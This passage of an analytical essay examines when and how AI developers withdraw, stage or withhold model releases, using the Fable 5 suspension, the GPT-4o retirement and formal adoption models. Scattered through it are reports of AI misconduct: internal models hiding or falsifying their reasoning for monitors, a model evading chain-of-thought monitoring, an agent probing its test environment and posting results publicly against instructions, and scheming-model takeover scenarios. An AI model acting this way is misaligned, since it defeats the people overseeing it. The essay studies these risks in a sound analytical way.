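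For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Damage on that scale could itself be a catastrophe, so the plan will prevent one only if Anthropic also acts firmly on earlier and weaker evidence. The post does not say what evidence would lead the company to withdraw a model voluntarily.

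### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The fastest known withdrawal of a frontier model began with a government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says an export control directive covering both models arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. About seven hours later, at 12:25 a.m., Kahn (2026) reported that the company was disabling all access.

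Government statements confirm that this was an export-control order. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a congressional committee.

The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models inside or outside the United States. It did not require Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

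Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis for the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed. The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

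It is doubtful that these rules cover the use of a hosted model. The bureau advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the technology. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June. Anthropic disputed the decision but complied at once, so these doubts did not delay the withdrawal.

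The evidence of danger is also disputed. According to Anthropic, the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit.

Kessler said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Anthropic had written on 30 June that the centre considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension removed little danger that other models did not already pose, but the company had a strong interest in reaching that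 conclusion.

Restoring access to the models took longer than withdrawing it. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter of 30 June, which withdrew the requirement for both models after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow. Anthropic had first trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

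The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours of deciding to do so. It is much weaker evidence of how soon a developer would discover an attack, since the order followed a research report and Anthropic knew of no harm. It also gives little reason to think a developer would act as fast without an order. Anthropic said that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to a recall, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

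Customers lost the models with almost no warning. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool and customer-facing service that used the models, then disable it or send its requests elsewhere. Even a company with only American staff could lose service. But Anthropic's other models still worked, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it.

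The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence, and the first to regain access waited two weeks. In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress reminded Lutnick that businesses and public agencies use such models to find and fix security flaws. Withdrawing a model that helps both attackers and defenders therefore makes defence harder, especially if attackers have other tools.

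### The retirement of GPT-4o

Consumers can become attached to a particular model, and this can delay its withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after the first attempt. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

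OpenAI could give way because it was replacing an old product and had not declared an emergency. It might well have held firm if the model had been helping people to make weapons. But the episode suggests that users' attachment could keep a model with a subtler fault in use. People liked GPT-4o partly for its warmth, and in April 2025 OpenAI had rolled back an update that made it too agreeable. Users who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to report it, and they may resist losing the model.

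After the April rollback, users still had a model with the same name and a similar manner. Restoring an earlier version is therefore easier than withdrawing a model that people rely on for company. A sudden withdrawal can also hurt the users most attached to the model. Advance notice would be kinder to them but would leave a dangerous model in use for longer.

### What remains after a model has gone

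Ending access to a model does not reverse the model's effects. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, the computers that had already crashed stayed broken. If somebody has used a model to write an exploit and published it, the exploit will work until the software's makers patch the flaw and users install the patch. A person who learned a dangerous technique from the model still knows it. Companies continue to run the code the model wrote, including any faults in it.

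A model's abilities can also survive in other models. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. Withdrawing the original model stops further copying, but its developer can't restrict or update the models already trained on its answers.

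O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish containing an incident from repairing its cause. If a pathogen design has already circulated widely, containment has failed. Closing access to the model or changing it is still worthwhile, because otherwise someone else may get a different design from it.

How much harm remains depends mostly on how long the developer takes to notice. If harmful uses happen at a steady rate r, discovery takes a time d and switching off takes a time s, the number of harmful uses before the end is

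r × (d + s)

Suppose a model is used a billion times a day and fails dangerously once in every 10 million uses, or 100 times a day. If the developer needs three days to notice and seven hours to withdraw the model, about 329 failures will occur. Withdrawing it instantly once the developer noticed would prevent only 29 of them. If the developer took two months to notice, as OpenAI did with the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, there would be about 6,000 failures, and instant withdrawal would still prevent only 29.

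Withdrawing a model works best against harm that requires continued access to it. An attacker using thousands of agents on the developer's servers loses them all when the developer shuts the model down, but the shutdown doesn't stop an attacker who already has a finished exploit. Biological misuse probably falls between these cases, since laboratory work takes weeks and a novice may need repeated help, while an expert may need the answer to only one question.

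### When withdrawal itself does damage

The longer a model has been available, the more people depend on it and the more harm its withdrawal can do. O'Brien and colleagues observe that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. Fable 5 had also been out for three days when it was withdrawn. None of these cases shows what would happen if a developer suddenly withdrew a model that hospitals, banks and software companies had used for a year.

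A shutdown would cut off all of those customers at once, so it could itself resemble a common-mode failure. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cause deaths or serious economic damage. It would also hurt the developer, whose customers might sue or move to a competitor. Contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service add to the pressure to restore a dangerous model, so the paper recommends emergency exceptions in such contracts. A developer therefore has reason to wait for stronger evidence before shutting a model down, while the harm continues.

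The usual reply is that customers can switch to a substitute. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout the suspension. New models arrive every few weeks, so many customers were using the previous one recently and could return to it with little loss. O'Brien and colleagues also want safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. In many offices, a withdrawal would then make some work slower or worse for a few weeks.

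Replacing a withdrawn model with an older one is less reassuring when the older model has the same fault. In the paper's case of the model that hijacks requests, the developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has tested them all. Switching to another company's model may not help either, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Limiting the model to approved customers is also risky if attackers can break into their accounts. In another of the paper's cases, the developer cuts off everyone for this reason.

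A fallback also has to work on the day a customer needs it. A hospital could cope with losing its model overnight if it still has staff who can draw up schedules by hand. If it has let those staff go, it may ask the developer to leave a faulty model running until it can find replacements for them.

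## The case for early and gradual release

One argument for iterative deployment is that a weak early model is easier to correct than a powerful later one, because withdrawing a model does less damage before people depend on it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it would deploy less powerful versions first to avoid situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right. OpenAI used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems generally smarter than humans.

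OpenAI developed the argument two years later in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once imagined AGI as a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. A developer that expects such a leap can prepare only by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. By 2025 OpenAI saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

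In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Laboratories cannot foresee how people will use or misuse a model.
2. What a developer learns from one model applies to the next.
3. Capability grows in small steps, so each release adds only a little danger.
4. People and institutions adapt to AI by using it.
5. Withholding a model does not make it safe.

If all five premises are true, the riskiest course is to work in secret for years and then release something very powerful, with safeguards that no real user has tried and a public that has had no practice. A developer that releases often will make more mistakes, but it will make them while they do little harm. The argument is much weaker if even one premise is false. If the steps between releases are large, for example, a developer could learn a great deal from a release and still cause a disaster.

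### What laboratories miss

Laboratories miss problems that users reveal. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy only after it had released the update to the public. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI could do this only because the attackers had to send their requests to its servers.

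Laboratory tests may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. That makes evidence from real use more valuable.

But a developer that cannot foresee what users will do cannot know that the first unexpected use will do little harm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, said that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

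Chaudhry's objection is strongest against releasing a model to everyone at once. The developer would also discover things it had not foreseen by closely observing a few thousand ordinary users, and a dangerous fault would reach far fewer people. The limits of laboratory testing are therefore a good reason to try a model with real users, but not necessarily with hundreds of millions of them.

### The dispute over GPT-2

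In a 2025 post, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" and attributed that caution to its old belief in a sudden leap to AGI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in deciding how to release the model, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan reports him saying that none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Brundage considered the staged release to be iterative deployment already, and he said that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

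OpenAI's earlier account supports him. In 2024 it described the staged release as an experiment that gave people time to assess the models, and did not call the caution excessive. It released GPT-3 through an API in 2020 partly so that it could change who had access if harmful uses appeared.

Both sides agree that GPT-2 did little harm, but they disagree about whether OpenAI was right to delay its full release. One side thinks the delay held back open research for months for nothing, while the other thinks it was a sensible way to find out whether the model was dangerous, since nobody could have known in February 2019. The model's harmlessness was not a complete surprise, because many academics said at the time that the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. But these critics had not measured the danger either, and OpenAI's partners measured part of it in studies during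 the delay.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports iterative deployment with proper precautions, argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he says the policy is meant to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off. GPT-2 only partly fits this description. OpenAI could have stopped before releasing the largest version, but it could not recall the smaller ones because it had published their weights.

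Brundage worried most about the burden of proof. He thought the 2025 post treated concerns as alarmist and required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company would stop releasing models. A developer that reasons this way will become less careful with every harmless release, even as its models become more capable. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that the new view suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The view may still be right, but this is a reason to check it against evidence from outside the company.

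The dispute is also about how far lessons from one model apply to another. OpenAI learned about fake news and detecting machine-written text from its work on GPT-2, but those lessons are little help with an agent that can break into a company's servers. OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6, and it had to adjust which high-risk requests they refused. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

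Procedures probably carry over to later models better than findings about a particular model do. A company that has learned to keep good logs, investigate misuse and restore an earlier version can do the same with a stronger model. But if it has learned to trust a model's written reasoning, that trust may be misplaced with the next one.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could do this, because some of its systems might differ greatly from anything it had deployed before. OpenAI argued that the impact would change little from one system to the next, but he was not convinced.

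Mowshowitz made a similar objection and listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible cases of sudden change. He expects the most important jumps to come later, when safety methods stop working. New capabilities could cause those methods to fail and, at the same time, make the failure more dangerous.

Some of the best evidence of jumps comes from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its internal code.

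| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected later | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

OpenAI did not publish the third column, which is calculated as e raised to minus the log-perplexity, assuming that the company uses natural logarithms. From GPT-4 to the recent model, the typical probability rose by only about seven percentage points, but the model became vastly more capable in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it moved to the model at 0.76, the model began to solve one question after another that the company's mathematicians had long thought about.

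Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He does not know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. He also thinks a similar burst of discoveries about how to train models is conceivable as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that the measure is limited because laboratories use different data and it does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. But a model's score can improve steadily even when its abilities change suddenly.

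Cybersecurity also changed abruptly when OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. In both fields, experience with the previous model would have been a poor guide to the danger of the new one.

Defenders of early release can reply that delays make the jumps between releases larger. If a developer trains three models and releases only the third, the public gets all three sets of changes at once. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a small case. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it did not reliably stay within its instructions and authorisation, then released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. As a result, users went straight from version 6 to version 6.2.

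The reply is right when an ability grows gradually over several models, but it doesn't help when the ability first appears in a single model, as seems to have happened with the mathematical results, because there is no intermediate model to release. The developer would have to create smaller steps by offering a weaker version or withholding some functions.

### Time to adapt

In a 2023 statement, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. Some of this seems to require experience with the technology. A school can't easily design sensible rules for AI-written homework before any pupils have handed it in, and most people take little interest in a technology they have never used.

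The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted that gradual change would help but thought this implied much slower releases. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander (2023) said that a company that believed the argument would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release another. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the next February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody believed society had even partly adapted to any of them.

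His objection is stronger now that OpenAI releases new models weeks apart. People and institutions also adapt at different speeds. A programmer can try a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital may need a year to change its procedures and a legislature several years to pass a law.

Alexander tried to reconstruct why a company that wanted gradual change might still hurry, although he had not asked OpenAI. He came up with three arguments:

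- **The race.** A careful developer with a two-year lead can slow down for two years before others catch up. It should save this time for when models are dangerous enough to teach researchers something useful about controlling them.
- **Computing power.** Fast research now would use up the easy improvements in methods. Later progress would then depend on buying more chips, which is slow and easy for others to notice, so a model slightly smarter than people could not quickly become much smarter.
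- **The fire alarm.** At some point AI will do something frightening, and governments will respond. It would be better if this happened years before the most dangerous systems exist than months before.

All three trade time now for more valuable time later, and Alexander doubted that the trade would work. OpenAI's lead had disappeared within months as Google, Facebook and Anthropic produced comparable language models. The safety researchers he spoke to already had more than enough to study in existing models. The plan would also require companies to use their lead for safety rather than to make money, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis.

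The Hugging Face attack was the kind of warning that people who make the fire-alarm argument expect, and OpenAI did pause some training afterwards. But the model mainly responsible was internal, so the warning did not depend on a public release. According to Bloomberg, the company has since resumed training its most capable systems with their internet access cut off.

Releases may also shorten the time people have to adapt. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a starting gun. He says it greatly increased the use of language models and spending on them, and brought more capital to OpenAI. He adds that if developers get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready, they influence one another. If he is right, an early release gives society more experience with today's models but also makes the next ones arrive sooner.

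Society can make some preparations without wide access to a model. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that if a model posed severe risks, its developer could warn the operators of critical infrastructure and limit API access before releasing it widely. It also mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA better to prevent biological attacks, a measure that may not involve AI at all. Such preparations require a warning and enough time to act on it.

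### The risks of keeping a model inside

Withholding a model may not make the world safe, because others will build something similar. OpenAI expected that capabilities available to only a few developers would eventually spread widely. If so, withholding a model only delays the danger, but the delay can still be valuable if software makers use it to fix their products.

The other problem is that the developer keeps using the unreleased model internally, perhaps with fewer safeguards than a public version would have. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety research group Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), points out that the company can also use the model for its most consequential work, above all the research that produces the next AI system.

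Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could go badly wrong. In the first, the company unknowingly uses a scheming model, one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developer did not intend, to automate AI research. Without anyone detecting it, the model gains access to more and more resources through ordinary work and could influence later systems. In the second, the model does what the company wants. Its research improves the company's next models, which speed up research further, and the company gains economic and political power that outsiders don't notice until it can disrupt democratic institutions.

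Commercial incentives could make such secrecy more likely. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, its developer may gain more from using it than from selling it to competitors. Stix and colleagues therefore expect that companies may reduce outside access to their best systems and never release some of them.

Outsiders know much less about internal use than about released products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that most legal duties begin when a developer releases a system. It also warns that an internal model may call other models, change the code they depend on and start training runs that affect later systems. A filter on its inputs or an occasional audit would catch only part of this.

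By November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people inside the companies thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

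The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models, but the claim fits what OpenAI published about GPT-6.2 Astra, and both companies have reported agents that went beyond their instructions. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then posted its results publicly on GitHub, though it had been told to share them on Slack.

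Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that neither company has announced a general halt to releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and covers its internal use of models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security.

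The usual reply is that an internal model reaches far fewer people and the company can watch it more closely. This is convincing for faults that would affect many customers at once and for misuse, although a spy or thief could still gain access to the model.

The reply is weaker for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The company has complete logs, but so did OpenAI when it missed weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Closer observation also helps less as models get better at hiding their reasoning. Conditions inside the laboratories have improved somewhat. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now applies similar controls to internal and outside use of GPT-6.2. The model's system card has a section on internal deployment, but system cards are usually published when a model is released, so a model that is never released may never have one.

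Withholding a model therefore does not make it safe, but the case for release must also show that withholding it is no safer than releasing it. A developer normally continues to use a model internally after releasing it, so release adds the risks of public use to those of internal use. Release lowers the total risk only if what outsiders discover prevents more harm, from this model or later ones, than public use causes. This is plausible for a slightly better chatbot, but much less plausible for a model that can break into well-protected systems, unless the safeguards are very strong.

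### Who gets to use the strongest models

Restricting access also concentrates power. If only laboratories, governments and large firms can use the best models, they alone get the scientific discoveries and the advantage over competitors. OpenAI argued in 2023 that wide access would decentralise power and let more people contribute ideas.

There are already signs of what people outside AI companies could miss when models are not released. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Exame reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which provide proof-checking software, said they had formally verified it. A mathematician elsewhere with the same idea could not have used the same model.

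Concentration of power is a serious objection to permanent secrecy, but selling access spreads power less than it may appear to. Subscribers can use a model, usually with restrictions, but the developer keeps the weights, sets the terms and has a stronger, unreleased model. Subscriptions also pay for the next model. Publishing the weights would spread power much further, but then nobody could withdraw the model from people who misuse it.

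Developers could share some of a model's benefits without releasing it to everyone. Business Today describes a proposal to offer advanced systems, without their full capabilities, through products for science, mathematics and business. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might similarly release technologies developed by an AI instead of the AI itself. A new drug or a software patch can help millions of people who never use the model that found it. But the company would keep the power to decide which problems the model worked on.

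### Release policies that the argument supports

The case for early release is strong when a model is only a modest improvement on the previous version and stays on its developer's servers. Users will find faults that tests missed, experience with the previous version is still relevant, and the developer can withdraw the new one. Mowshowitz thinks developers can responsibly be far more aggressive in releasing models they control than in publishing weights.

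A model with a large new capability needs a smaller first release, such as a trial of several weeks with a random sample of subscribers. Mowshowitz argues that iterative deployment works only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI promised in 2023 to change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, but it did not say what measurement would show this.

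Under Pachocki's more specific proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not develop models beyond it until they reached a stated milestone, such as a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. The limit would apply to training, so it would also cover models that nobody intends to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. No company has committed to a limit.

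If a model is too dangerous for the public, its developer needs safeguards before its own staff use it. Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use, limiting which employees have access and setting up a board to oversee internal deployment. They also want companies to tell the relevant government agencies what the model can do and to prepare emergency plans with those agencies. These measures would reduce the danger from secrecy without requiring the company to release the model.

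## How fast is too fast: learning by releasing and learning by waiting

A developer that intends to release a model still has to decide how long to wait before each step. Whether the release is fast or slow depends on how that wait compares with how long it takes to find a fault, how long it takes to fix it, and how long society needs to prepare for what the model can do. Two weeks is long enough to find a fault that users report on the first day, but not one that takes two months to appear.

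### Three clocks

The first interval is the time between people starting to use a model and somebody recognising a fault in it. This took about three days for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI took more than two months to recognise the behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after Astra, so a fault in Astra that took that long to recognise could have gone unnoticed until after GPT-6.1 Sol was out.

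The second period runs from the discovery of a fault until it can no longer do harm. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the older GPT-4o. Repairs take longer when they depend on other people. The serious software flaws that Anthropic reported during Project Glasswing took an average of two weeks to patch, and users then had to install the patches.

The third clock covers everyone affected by a model's abilities, whether or not they use the model. It can run for years, and it matters most if the developer's safeguards fail or another developer offers the same abilities without safeguards.

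Suppose a stage of a release lasts for time T, and a fault takes time d to find and a further time f to fix. If T is shorter than d, the stage ends before anyone discovers the fault. If T is between d and d + f, the developer knows about the fault when the next stage is due but hasn't fixed it, and must either delay or release a model it knows to be faulty. Only if T is longer than d + f can the developer find and fix the fault on schedule. Because d and f differ from fault to fault, the length of a stage determines which faults the developer can find and fix before the next one.

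Researchers can find some faults by testing a model for longer, but others appear only when people use it, and the developer learns nothing about those by waiting another month to release it. The right delay therefore depends on both how bad a danger is and how people learn about it.

### A worked example

A small example shows what a developer gains and loses by waiting. Its numbers are invented and come from none of the published models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is harmful. A safe model produces benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. A harmful one produces no benefits and causes a loss of 150. Releasing the model now is worth

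0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3

The developer could instead test the model for one period and release it in the second unless the tests reveal the harm. Let s be the chance that waiting reveals the harm if the model is harmful. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − s) × 150 = −6 + 15s

A developer that waits gives up a period of benefits, worth 9 on average, and avoids an expected loss of 15s, so waiting is better only if s exceeds 0.6. If s is below 0.4, releasing after the wait has a negative expected value, and the developer would do better to drop the model. If nobody learns anything during the delay, s is zero, and the developer loses a period of benefits without reducing the danger.

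If the developer can withdraw a harmful model early enough to cut the loss from 150 to 30, immediate release is worth 15 and waiting is worth 6 + 3s, which is at most 9. Immediate release is therefore better even if the tests are perfect. This holds only for harm that stops when access does, and only if somebody notices the harm in time.

A trial is a third option. The developer gives the model to 5% of users in the first period and to everyone in the second, unless the trial reveals the harm. Suppose that benefits and losses are both proportional to the number of users. In the trial, a safe model yields 0.5 and a harmful one costs 7.5. If the trial misses the harm, the model does the other 142.5 of damage after the full release. With r as the chance that the trial reveals the harm, this plan is worth

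0.9 × 10.5 − 0.1 × 7.5 − 0.1 × (1 − r) × 142.5 = −5.55 + 14.25r

If laboratory tests have a 30% chance of revealing the harm and real users have a 90% chance, waiting is worth −1.5, immediate release 3 and the trial about 7.3. The trial's value is so high because real users are much more likely than laboratory tests to reveal the harm. If they were no more likely to reveal it, the values of the trial and of waiting would differ by less than half a unit either way.

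The trial doesn't help when a single user can cause the whole loss. Suppose one user would use a harmful model for an attack that causes a loss of 150. If that person is in the trial, the attack happens during the trial. If not, the trial goes smoothly and the attack happens after the full release. The expected loss is 15 in both cases, so the plan is worth −5.55, which is worse than releasing the model to everyone at once. A trial could still help if the developer saw the attacker preparing and stopped the attack, but the monitoring, not the small number of users, would have prevented the loss.

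| Situation | Release now | Wait one period | Trial on 5% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 150, in proportion to users | 3 | −6 + 15s | −5.55 + 14.25r |
| Withdrawal cuts the loss to 30 | 15 | 6 + 3s | 6.45 + 2.85r |
| One user can cause the whole loss of 150 | 3 | −6 + 15s | −5.55 |

The size of the loss matters too. If it were 1,500, immediate release would be worth −132, and releasing after a wait would be worthwhile only if s exceeded 0.94. A developer facing a possible catastrophe would need very convincing tests before releasing the model at all.

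### When society cannot switch back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that it may be unable to give up. Each sector of the model economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to the technology's power.

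Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is on its way, λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is, and η the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The old and new technologies have qualities Qₒ and Qₙ, which grow at rates gₒ and gₙ. The new technology suits the sector to a degree α and would cause it damage h per unit of quality, and society discounts the future at a rate ρ. A sector should switch when

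αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (h − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gets now. The right side is the expected loss from being trapped. The first term in the brackets is the value of all future output the sector could have produced with the old technology, and the second is the value of all future damage, minus what the new technology still produces.

Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely. After t quiet years, the odds that one is coming are multiplied by e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, and the average wait is 20 years if one is coming. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. Sectors with little to lose should switch to the new technology first, and the rest should follow at an increasing rate as confidence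 grows. If damage is one to five times a sector's output and half of the sectors can't switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years when the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

In this model, a more powerful technology should spread more slowly, because it also does more damage and because a short delay gives up little compared with benefits that will keep growing for a long time. This result applies only when the possible damage is larger than the technology's output. In sectors where the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

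Private companies adopt too early in this model because they count only the damage that falls on them. A company that gains from a launch has the same incentive to hurry. But Acemoglu and Lensman measure adoption by whole sectors over decades, so their 40-year figure can't be used to set the gap between a preview and a general release. The model supports a longer delay for AI in a few dangerous uses more strongly than it supports keeping a chatbot from consumers.

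It also depends on the strong assumption that society becomes more confident at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for a model's ability to write exploits, which testers can measure before release, but much less so for sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests missed and the public noticed within days.

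### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024) drops that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely society uses AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out equals the share of society that has adopted it, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

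Let b be the benefit of AI in a period, d the damage if it is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and β the weight the planner gives to the second period. If the planner can reverse the decision, adopting AI fully at once is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

The last term is the benefit of continuing if AI turns out to be safe. With b = 1, d = 3, μ = 0.4 and β = 0.9, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but the second has an expected gain of 0.54. A planner who expects AI to do net harm at first should therefore still try it. Gans calls this learning by doing and compares it with lab learning, in which tests can reveal the harm without any adoption.

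| How the planner learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | An optimist should slow down, a pessimist may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | An optimist should slow down, a pessimist should not change |

The table compares each planner with one who cannot learn. An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm, based on the evidence so far. Surprisingly, a pessimist may adopt a little AI even though the step is permanent, because good news could justify much wider use later.

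Gans had in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which he considers similar to those of earlier information technologies. Society can endure these harms for a while and then respond. If the first sign of harm is a catastrophe, society can still learn from it, but too late to prevent that loss. The argument for fast release is therefore strongest for harms that are gradual, visible and repairable.

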